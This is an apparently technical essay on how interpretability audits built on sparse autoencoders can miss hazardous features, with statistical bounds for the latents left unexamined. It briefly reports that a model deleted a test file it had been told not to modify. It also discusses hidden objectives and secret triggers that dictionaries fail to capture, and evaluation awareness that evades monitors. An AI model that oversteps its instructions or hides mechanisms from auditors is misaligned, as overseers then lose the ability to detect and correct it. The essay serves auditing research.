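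These percentages don't carry over to language models, whose features are neither random directions nor independent of one another. The bias towards frequent features probably does, because it follows from the loss. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the model could list every London borough but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

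Whether an SAE learns a latent for a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the SAE's training text, which auditors can change. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Google's Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope, a public collection of general-purpose SAEs for the same models, and had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. A concept can therefore be missing because it was rare in the SAE's training text, even if the model handles it well. In the extreme case, a secret trigger phrase that never occurs in that text adds nothing to the loss, so training does not push the SAE to learn a latent for it.

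### The part an SAE fails to rebuild

Researchers often call an SAE's reconstruction error its dark matter. If the error were pure noise, it would say little about missed features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it has structure. When an SAE misses a feature that has its own direction, the error contains that feature's activity, and a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation $x$ can often recover it. The researchers therefore looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

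$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, for many public SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and about half in a typical case. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, explaining 70 to 95% of its variance. Larger SAEs also had their largest errors mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so an auditor who moves to a larger dictionary will recover some of the missed features but still do worst on mostly the same tokens.

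The other half of the error is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on each half, and the ones trained on this half reconstructed their input less well and had less interpretable latents than the ones trained on the predictable half. This suggests that it contains fewer features of the kind an SAE can learn. Both halves raised the next-token loss in proportion to their size, so this half still affects the model's predictions.

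How much of the error would disappear with a large enough dictionary? Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of the larger Gemma model. With a dictionary of $m$ latents, the unexplained share of the variance is

$$0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}$$

This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents, 22% for a million, and never less than 18.6%. Shi and colleagues point out that the floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured and describes one way of training SAEs. If it holds, auditors can't bring everything into the frame by enlarging the dictionary.

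Later work has examined the error's effect as well as its size. Shi and colleagues calculate that 39% of the weighted influence on the answer passed through error nodes in the unpruned attribution graphs from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* work on a small 18-layer model. An activation component's share of the variance can be a very poor guide to its influence on the answer. The survey describes a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who found, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the direction in the activation that makes the model more likely to produce it. Combinations of up to 16 such directions captured only 6 to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation. When the researchers swapped that part for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the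 rest.

The survey found no replication of that experiment, and nobody has tested whether ordinary SAEs miss the small part that matters. But dictionaries can waste entries on parts that don't matter. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE that used 593 latents for a direction with no effect on the model's output after the first token, whereas an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

### Latents that do not come back

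SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If two runs that differ only in the seed produce different latents, an auditor who uses one run will miss anything that only the other would have found. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the latents from two such runs and called a pair shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 30% were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

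Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its closest counterpart in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A latent that fails to recur is therefore not necessarily noise.

For a fuller comparison, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They estimated each latent's chance of reappearing as the share of other runs containing a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The two groups differed in several recorded properties:

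| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which they fire, on average | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Labels that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The unstable latents also had very strong activations less often. The researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one so that the total activity removed was roughly equal. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. But this damage was averaged over ordinary text, so, as with coverage by causal effect, it is weak evidence about a hazard with a rare trigger.

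An unstable latent may also come from a feature that every run finds in a different form. Individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which several true features lay in a shared plane. Each run found the plane but divided it up differently. In such a case, the auditor's frame includes the right region, but the latents listed for that region may not match any feature the model uses. The researchers don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way.

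More training helps, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on various amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already good with the smaller amounts of data. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

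These overall figures can hide larger changes in which features are found. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries on artificial data with three seeds. Between seeds, 55.47% of the known features crossed the usual threshold for counting as recovered, but the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent changed by at most 0.0054 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team could therefore publish almost the same recovery score for three dictionaries that each miss different features. The study did not test real language models, and some of its features may have crossed the threshold after only a small change.

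To the extent that the random seed alone decides which features an SAE misses, the misses are unrelated to how hazardous the features are. Auditors can find more of these features by training several SAEs with different seeds and examining them all. They can also use the overlap between runs to estimate how many features none of the runs found. But a feature that the training objective disfavours will be missing from every run.

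### The latents that seem most important

Auditors with limited time might start with the latents that matter most to the model. A common measure of importance is how much next-token loss rises when a latent is set to zero. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the latents ranked highest by this measure recurred less often across runs than randomly chosen ones. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

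The cause is that some numbers in a language model's activations are enormous at a few tokens, often the first in a text. These massive activations can put up to 99.9% of all variance along a single direction, and an SAE has many equally good ways to rebuild that direction. It can use one latent that points exactly along it, or several that point partly along it and partly sideways, so long as the sideways parts cancel. For example, two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each firing with strength 5, add up to (6, 0), which lies exactly along the first axis. Removing the second latent leaves (3, 4), which has half the intended signal and a large sideways error.

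Removing such a latent does a lot of damage, so it ranks as important even if it doesn't represent a concept. In tests on four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top latents and reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage. The latents responsible made up about 1% of each dictionary, but most of the top 50 in the worst-affected models.

The correction is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An auditor with an existing SAE can get a similar result by leaving latents that point partly along the dominant direction out of the ranking. Either way, the correction repairs the ranking much more than the dictionary, and only 44–68% of all latents recurred even after it. It also changes what counts as important. When Delisle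 and Tan left those latents out on GPT-2, the average effect of a top-50 latent fell from 0.097 to 0.013.

Not every SAE needs the correction. On two Gemma models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred without it, and designs that penalise how strongly latents fire, like the loss used for Claude 3 Sonnet, gave 95% or more on every model in the comparison. These results do not contradict those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for important latents to recur more often, and the trend reversed only at the very top of the list, where an auditor would start reading.

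Massive activations distort coverage by variance too. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w}$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Reporting 99.96% as an audit's coverage would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

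### Errors among the latents that auditors examine

The comparison so far has assumed that auditors judged the examined latents correctly. If they did not, they will also draw the wrong conclusions about the rest, even from a representative sample.

A latent can get a good label without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by how well they predicted where a latent fires. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the model fresh noise in place of each word, so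 the labels did carry some information. But the latents from the random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, so a simple label could fit them just by describing the text.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They held the latents' directions at or near their random starting values while training the other parts as usual, and the label scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Shi and colleagues add that the thresholds and other parts still learned from the data, and that an SAE with frozen directions did markedly worse in an experiment on controlling which name a model uses to complete a sentence. So learned directions carry information that label scores barely reflect. Repeating the training with different random seeds is a better test. In the GPT-2 study, SAEs trained on a randomised copy of the model could still get high label scores, but few of their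 latents recurred across seeds.

A latent with an accurate label may still not fire on some text that fits the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activate a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and checked whether the latent fired on them. In a Gemma SAE with a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents with very good label scores fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. People compared a sample of the new passages that didn't activate the latent with the originals, without knowing which was which, and called 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

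If a latent labelled "requests for help with fraud" behaved like those 23, a monitor built on it would miss at least four out of five such requests. How often a latent fires barely predicts its sensitivity, as the correlation between the two was only −0.06. Tian and colleagues could test only latents that fired often enough to supply 15 passages in two million tokens and that still fired on shortened text. About a fifth of their sample met both conditions, so we don't know whether rare latents are more or less sensitive. Wider dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity, so an auditor who enlarges the dictionary to find more features may get latents that are individually less reliable.

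In the most extreme failure, a latent points in the right direction but never fires. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal audited a toy model with 22 known features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 never fired, but only one of those 17 met the usual similarity threshold of 0.90. When Bal repeated the training with stricter controls, 3 of the 18 latents that met the threshold never fired. Removing such a latent has no effect on the model because its activity is already zero.

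The well-trained SAE missed a feature because the toy model had stored two features on opposite ends of one direction. The SAE gave both the same latent, which can fire for only one end. Bal could still produce the neglected feature by pushing the activation in the opposite direction. Steering the model along this direction would therefore suggest that the auditors had found the feature, but a monitor that relies on the latent firing would never detect it. The evidence from real models is thin. Bal tried 83 concepts on GPT-2 and found a passable match for 7, one of which did not fire when its concept was present.

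### Does being hazardous make a feature easier to miss?

Of the recorded properties, frequency is the best-supported predictor of whether an SAE learns a feature at all. In addition to the evidence from artificial data and the loss, Engels and colleagues note that Templeton and colleagues could use how often a city, animal or chemical element occurs in text to predict whether an SAE would learn it. The relation is less consistent for latents that an SAE has already learned. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents were the least likely to recur and the most common were the most likely, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. The loss gives a clear reason to expect activation strength to matter, since a feature that fires ten times as strongly can be a hundred times rarer and still add as much to the loss when missed. However, no experiment here varied strength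 while holding frequency fixed. Context also matters, because what an SAE learns depends on the text chosen to train it, and SAEs of every size do badly on some tokens.

Auditors can correct for frequency among the unexamined latents in the dictionary by giving rare ones more weight, because they can measure how often each latent fires. They have no such measurement for features the SAE never learned, so they could not correct for those omissions this way even if frequency explained all of them.

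Whether hazard matters in its own right is a question about features that are otherwise alike. With $X$ standing for frequency, strength and context, and $Y = 1$ for a hazardous feature, one would need to compare

$$P(\text{missed} \mid X, Y = 1) \quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{missed} \mid X, Y = 0)$$

None of these experiments measured either quantity. The artificial features have no meaning, so none of them is hazardous, and the seed studies sorted latents by stability and wording but did not judge their safety. Wu and Che planted hidden objectives in real models and found them in the part their first dictionary could not reconstruct. However, they did not report planting harmless objectives of similar frequency and strength for comparison.

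Hazardous features may be easier or harder to find than harmless ones. Fraud and deception are common subjects in ordinary text, so an SAE will probably learn latents for them, such as Templeton and colleagues' latent for scam emails. An SAE is much less likely to learn a mechanism that makes a model misbehave on a rare signal, but mainly because the mechanism is rarely active, and a harmless feature that is equally rare would be just as easy to miss. Hazard itself seems more likely to affect whether a feature is found if training pressure has made the model's haz
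ardous features less readable.

An experiment could settle this for a given model and type of hazard by planting matched pairs of hazardous and harmless features and counting how many of each an SAE recovers. It would have to be large, whereas Wu and Che's main test had six runs. If the true recovery rates were 33% for hazardous features and 43% for harmless ones, researchers would need about 370 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, even if they treated every planted feature as independent.

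## What follows if nothing is assumed about the unexamined features?

Without evidence that the unexamined features resemble the examined ones, auditors can still use the audit's records to work out a range, though not a single number. Statisticians call the two ends of this range worst-case bounds.

### Deriving the range

Let $f$ be the share of latents that auditors examined and $p$ the share of those that turned out to be hazardous. As before, $q$ is the unknown share among the rest. By the law of total probability, the overall rate is the average of $p$ and $q$, weighted by the size of each group:

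$$P(Y=1) = f\,p + (1-f)\,q$$

The auditors know $f$ and $p$. All they know about $q$ is that it lies between 0 and 1, so they put in each extreme:

$$f\,p \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; f\,p + (1-f)$$

In the running example, $f$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.0002, so the overall rate lies between 0.002% and 90.002%, or between 20 and 900,020 hazardous latents. Every value in this range fits the records equally well, so a better analysis of the same records can't narrow it. If the auditors had found no hazardous latents, the range would be 0 to 90%.

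The width of the range is $1-f$, so it depends only on coverage. Even if reviewers checked each of the 100,000 latents ten times and removed all doubt about the labels, the range would still be 90 percentage points wide. Examining another 100,000 latents would reduce it to 80 points. To bring the upper end down to 1%, reviewers would have to examine 99% of the dictionary and find nothing.

Surveys have the same problem. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, estimated how many young Americans had a job in 1991. Of the 6,812 people in the original sample, 5,556 reported their employment status, and 78.0% of those were employed. The remaining 18.4% of the sample gave no answer, so the true share could be anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%. Sampling error shifts each end of that range by only about one point. A larger sample with the same response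 rate would reduce the sampling error but not the 18-point gap caused by nonresponse.

A range like this also makes an estimate's assumptions easy to see. The survey's published weights give an employment rate of 79.6%, which is inside the range. But that figure is right only if 86.7% of the people who did not answer had jobs, and Horowitz and Manski cite research finding that people who dropped out of the survey had lower employment than those who stayed.

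For an audit, the range covers only the latents in the dictionary, because auditors can't calculate $f$ for features that nobody extracted. Anthropic reports a likely example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and the activation verbalizer's explanations referred to a grader on about a tenth of the tokens. The researchers found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader, and suspected that the dictionary was too small to learn one. Even auditors who examined every latent would have missed that concept.

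### Too wide to use?

Jiang and Ding (2018) report in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* that the survey statistician William Cochran discussed bounds of this kind in 1953 but set them aside because they were often too wide to be useful. In 1954, Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey used them to show how nonresponse could have affected the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour. Horowitz and Manski complain that later researchers did not pursue the idea and concentrated on assumptions strong enough to give a single number. Their own work revived the bounds, which Manski (2003) developed into a general approach in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*.

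Critics object that nobody believes either end of the range. The upper end of the running example requires all 900,000 unexamined latents to be hazardous, although many of them surely represent things like punctuation. Donald Rubin shared Cochran's view as late as 2005. Manski replies that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. People who disagree about the missing cases can at least all accept the range, then argue openly about which assumptions to add.

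At 10% coverage, the range is worthless as an estimate, as critics say. It is still useful for checking other people's claims, because anyone who reports a narrower figure must have assumed something about the unexamined latents and can be asked what they assumed. When few cases are missing, the range can be narrow enough to report as a finding.

### A case with few missing answers

One figure in the Mythos Preview card comes close to this. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model was aware of being evaluated in the simulated scenarios used for automated behavioural audits. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then applied the activation verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns and graded its explanations and the model's responses for signs of awareness. They found signs in 7.6% of turns and none in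 83.0%. The remaining 9.4% were ambiguous.

If none of the ambiguous turns involved awareness, the rate is 7.6%. If all of them did, it is 17.0%. A reader who simply drops them gets

$$\frac{7.6}{7.6 + 83.0} = 8.4\%$$

Dropping the ambiguous turns amounts to assuming that about one in twelve of them involved awareness, the same proportion as among the clear turns. The proportion is probably higher, because these turns were ambiguous precisely because they contained some indication of awareness. If it were half, the overall rate would be 12.3%.

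The range from 7.6% to 17.0% also depends on the clear classifications being right. In a control set of about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions, the researchers found unspoken awareness in only seven, so false alarms seem rare there. Anthropic cautions that they could be more common in higher-stakes conversations. A separately built probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so one or both must be wrong fairly often. If 5% of the turns classed as showing no awareness did involve it, the upper end would rise to about 21%.

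### Assumptions that narrow the range

When the range is too wide, auditors can add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows it. Some assumptions limit the values that $Y$ can take. If $Y$ lies between $K_0$ and $K_1$, the range for its average is $(K_1 - K_0)(1-f)$ wide. For severity scored from 0 to 10, the range would be nine points wide at 10% coverage. If the scale had no maximum, the average would have no upper bound.

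Auditors may also be able to rule out a hazard in some latents without reviewing them. Suppose 300,000 of the unexamined latents never fired on a large sample of text, and the auditors count these as harmless. The upper end of the range then drops from 90% to 60%. But this is risky, because a latent for a secret trigger would also not fire on ordinary text.

Knowing why cases are missing can also help. Jiang and Ding studied a survey of HIV in rural Malawi in which some people had refused a test, were in hospital, had moved away, or had their results lost through carelessness. Moving away and lost results were probably unrelated to infection, so Jiang and Ding treated those cases as missing at random. They applied worst-case bounds only to the people who had refused or were in hospital, since those reasons could easily be related to infection.

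In an audit, suppose reviewers work through the latents in random order and run out of time after 110,000. They have judged 100,000 of these, 20 of them hazardous, and set aside 10,000 as too hard to interpret. The 890,000 they never reached are missing for a reason unrelated to hazard. The rate among the 110,000 therefore applies to the whole dictionary, apart from chance, and it lies between

$$\frac{20}{110{,}000} = 0.02\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10{,}020}{110{,}000} = 9.1\%$$

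This is a tenth of the original width, and it requires only examining the latents in random order and recording why any were left unjudged.

Jiang and Ding also assumed monotonicity, which means that a quantity can change in only one direction. HIV infection is permanent, so if someone tests positive one year, any missing result from a later year must be positive, and if they test negative, any missing result from an earlier year must be negative. Using the reasons and this assumption, they cut the width of the range by more than half. Auditors who compare snapshots of a model can't apply the assumption directly, because developers train models partly to remove hazardous behaviour.

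A more natural version for an audit is that the hazard rate never rises down the reviewers' ranking. If the 100,000 examined latents are the top of that ranking, $q$ can be no higher than $p$, and the total number of hazards must lie between 20 and 200. This assumption lowers the upper bound by 899,820. It may well be false, since a ranking by alarming concepts would put relaxed emotions near the bottom, yet these made an early Mythos Preview more destructive. The audit's records can't refute the assumption, and Manski points out that this is true of any assumption that concerns only the missing outcomes. A milder option is to cap how far $q$ may differ from $p$ and vary the cap, as in a sensitivity analysis.

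### Adding predictions from a language model

Auditors often have some information about latents they have not examined, such as an automatic label. A language model could use this information to predict, with some errors, which ones are hazardous. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) shows how to narrow the range with predictions that may be inaccurate or biased.

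Their example is customer ratings from 1 to $M$, where the decision to leave a rating can depend on what the rating would have been. They calculate the range of possible averages with two linear programs, which find the smallest and largest values of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Each unknown $w(y)$ is the number of customers with true opinion $y$ who left no rating for each one who did. Without further information, the only constraints are that no $w(y)$ is negative and that the missing customers add up to the right total. The highest average then comes from giving every missing customer the top rating, which is the ordinary worst-case bound.

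A language model next reads every customer's conversation, including those of customers who left no rating, and assigns each a score $F$. This adds a constraint for every score $s$:

$$\sum_y \alpha(s,y)\, w(y) = \beta(s)$$

Here $\alpha(s,y)$ is the share of all customers who left rating $y$ and received score $s$, and $\beta(s)$ is the share who left no rating and received score $s$. Both are known. Assigning the top rating to every customer who left no rating now usually breaks a constraint, because customers who leave the top rating tend to have higher scores than those who leave none.

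The constraints rest on one assumption, that the score has no connection with whether a customer left a rating, once the true opinion $Y$ and the recorded properties $X$ are fixed:

$$F \perp R \mid Y, X$$

In an audit, this means that the model flags the same share of hazardous latents among the examined as among the unexamined, and likewise for harmless ones. Suppose it flags 15 of the 20 hazardous latents that reviewers found and 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 9,740 of the 900,000 unexamined latents. If $h$ of these 900,000 are hazardous,

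$$0.75\,h + 0.01\,(900{,}000 - h) = 9{,}740$$

and $h$ is 1,000. With only two possible values of $Y$, a single yes-or-no prediction has reduced the range to one number. With five possible ratings it would usually leave a range.

When hazards are rare, $h$ is extremely sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the model's false-alarm rate among the unexamined latents were 1.08% instead of 1%, $h$ would be 27, and at 0.9% it would be about 2,200. Auditors would therefore have to defend the assumed rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

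It would probably fail by more than that if reviewers chose latents for their alarming labels and the model based its predictions on the same labels. Harmless latents that sound dangerous would then be more likely to be examined and more likely to be flagged. The false-alarm rate would be higher among the examined latents than among the rest, and the equation would underestimate the number of hazards. To avoid this, auditors could compare only latents that had the same chance of selection, or base the predictions on evidence not used in the selection, such as what the model writes when they amplify a latent.

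The method also needs hazardous examples to estimate how often the model flags a hazardous latent. Auditors who have found none have no estimate to use in place of the 0.75. The same 9,740 flags would then be consistent with any number of hazardous latents from about 750 to all 900,000.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing invented customers determined who would leave a rating. The predictions cut the average width of the range from 2.05 points to 0.23. Having a model answer factual questions as a neutral auditor, such as whether the problem was solved, worked better than having it imagine being the customer. The imagined customer's personality was more likely to affect both the score and the decision to leave a rating. These results are encouraging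 for ratings, but the nonresponse was simulated and the outcome was far more common than a hazardous latent. The researchers also provide a version of the linear program that lets the assumption fail by a chosen amount, which widens the range again.

### Giving the unexamined part its worst influence

Counting hazards gives such wide ranges because any unexamined latent might be hazardous. A claim about effects can do better, since the model's weights limit how much each part can change an answer. Suppose the examined parts of a model give the correct answer a lead of 3 over its nearest rival, and unexamined part $i$ can reduce that lead by at most $b_i$. The answer is certain to be correct if

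$$3 - \sum_i b_i > 0$$

This holds whatever the unexamined parts represent. If the $b_i$ add up to 2, the auditors have proved that the answer is correct, but a sum of 5 leaves open whether it is correct.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to prove a minimum accuracy for a model. They assume that every part of the model they can't explain takes the value that does the most damage. They call this a pessimal ablation, whereas an ordinary ablation removes a part of the model to see what changes. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy.

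They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and none of the other processing layers found in a language model. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, and copies what it attends to. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, so the researchers could compare each guarantee with the true accuracy. Some of the averages over the 151 models:

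| Type of proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also take the worst case of some parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variation | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate two parts and bound the errors crudely | 4 million | 0.0003% |

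The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first and loses less than five points. It works because a model of this form that gets certain simple sequences right must also get the more complicated ones right.

The proofs that take less computation give weaker guarantees because they treat parts of the model separately. Suppose one part adds $y$ to the lead of the correct answer and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ is either 0 or 10, so the two always cancel. A proof that uses the worst case for each part separately sets $y = 0$ for the first and $y = 10$ for the second, so it has to allow for the lead falling by 10. The correction in the table moves the variation that two parts share into one of them, where it can cancel. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

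The remaining error was small and had no pattern that the researchers could describe. The matrix that determines the head's attention has one main pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. This matrix is the product of several others. When the researchers simplified each of those separately, they had to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee trivial.

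If 10,000 unexplained parts each change the output by up to 0.01, their combined effect could be up to 100. If their signs were random and independent, it would typically be about 1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it explains why the effects cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

Even a tight guarantee of this kind would not show that a hazard is absent. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs on which the model might be wrong, and any one of them could be a secret trigger. The proof also requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an equally exact definition of deception.

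### Larger models

Later work has extended these proofs to other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Using their explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time needed to test every input. Where the explanation was incomplete, the guaranteed accuracy could fall to zero. Neither of two explanations published by earlier teams gave a useful guarantee on its own. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to test explanations, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof.

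The networks that Gross and colleagues studied had no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers in a language model that process each token separately. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues showed that the MLP in a small model trained on modular addition approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each unit. This let them bound the layer's error on all inputs without testing each one. They warn that an unexplained MLP gives an attacker many ways to alter the model's behaviour, and so weakens any guarantee.

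*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to avoid having to write a new proof by hand for each model. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that uses one set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error at one layer, the error at the next is at most

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $e_l$ is the new error that arises there. If every layer could double an error and added 0.01 of its own, the bound after 20 layers would exceed 10,000. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

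Part of the new error comes from several latents acting on the same MLP unit at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. With the penalty, the strongest latent's average share of the total input to a unit rose from 30% to 80%, while the reconstruction loss rose by only about 20%. Engineers can therefore design a dictionary to be easier to bound, but nobody has yet made one good enough for a bound on a full language model.

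A more modest aim is to bound what an SAE fails to reconstruct, since that remainder lies outside the auditors' frame. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for GPT-2, one layer at a time. For each test sentence, they took a region of activations covering the versions produced by swapping words for synonyms, and calculated an upper limit on the SAE's error in any single number of the activation. The limit was typically below 1 at layer 1 and rose in later layers. Searches for inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly also found larger errors in the later layers, so the rise is not just a weakness of the calculation. Even a limit of 1 allows a lot of hidden activity, because GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, and an error of 1 in each would give a total error with a length of about 28.

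Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE at layer 6 to keep the worst-case error small, which lowered the limit by about 90%. Even so, for only two or three of the 20 most active latents could they guarantee a place in the top 20 after synonyms replaced the original words. They attributed this largely to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word. An auditor may therefore see quite different top latents on two versions of the same sentence. In one of their examples, swapping in a synonym replaced latents about growing a pathogen with latents about workplace culture.

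These limits apply to each layer separately, because the software that calculates them can't yet handle the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carries certification through up to four layers, but only on a synthetic transformer. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case, so that proofs could assume leftover errors mostly cancel. That assumption is reasonable for random noise but much less so for a mechanism that someone has planted, since its parts would work together to push the output in one direction.

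## What does a random sample of the unexamined features show?

Worst-case bounds are wide because auditors know nothing about the features they did not examine. They can learn something by examining a few more, if they choose them at random. In the running example, a computer picks 3,000 of the 900,000 unexamined latents and reviewers judge each one. Each unexamined latent has a 1-in-300 chance of selection, so the data are missing completely at random. Analysts usually have to assume this, but these auditors know it because they drew the sample themselves. A hazardous latent with an innocent label is as likely to be picked as one labelled "deception". How the auditors chose the original 100,000 no longer matters, because they have already judged those. The only unknown is $q$, the hazardous share of the remaining 900,000, which they can estimate directly from the new sample.

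### The rule of three

Suppose the reviewers find no hazard in the sample. If a share $q$ of the latents is hazardous, the probability of $n$ clean draws is about $(1-q)^n$. The larger $q$ is, the less likely a clean sample becomes, so the auditors look for the value at which the probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean draws, the limit is 0.1%, or about 900 hazardous latents. Adding the 20 already found gives at most about 920 in the whole dictionary, compared with the worst-case bound of 900,020. The limit can be wrong, because if $q$ were above it, up to 5% of audits would still draw a clean sample.

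If the sample contains one hazard, the 3 increases to about 4.7, and if it contains two, to about 6.3. One hazard in 3,000 draws would raise the limit to about 1,400 latents.

A limit of 900 still allows for many hazards. If the unexamined latents were hazardous at the same rate as the examined ones, 180 of them would be hazardous, and a random sample of 3,000 would miss all 180 more than half the time. The table shows how quickly the required sample size grows as hazards become rarer.

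| Hazardous latents among the 900,000 | Chance that 3,000 draws find at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 180 | 45% | 14,900 |
| 50 | 15% | 52,300 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 406,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 855,000 |

Random sampling can therefore show with little effort that hazardous latents are uncommon, but it is impractical for showing that there are none. If there is only one, auditors must examine 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding it.

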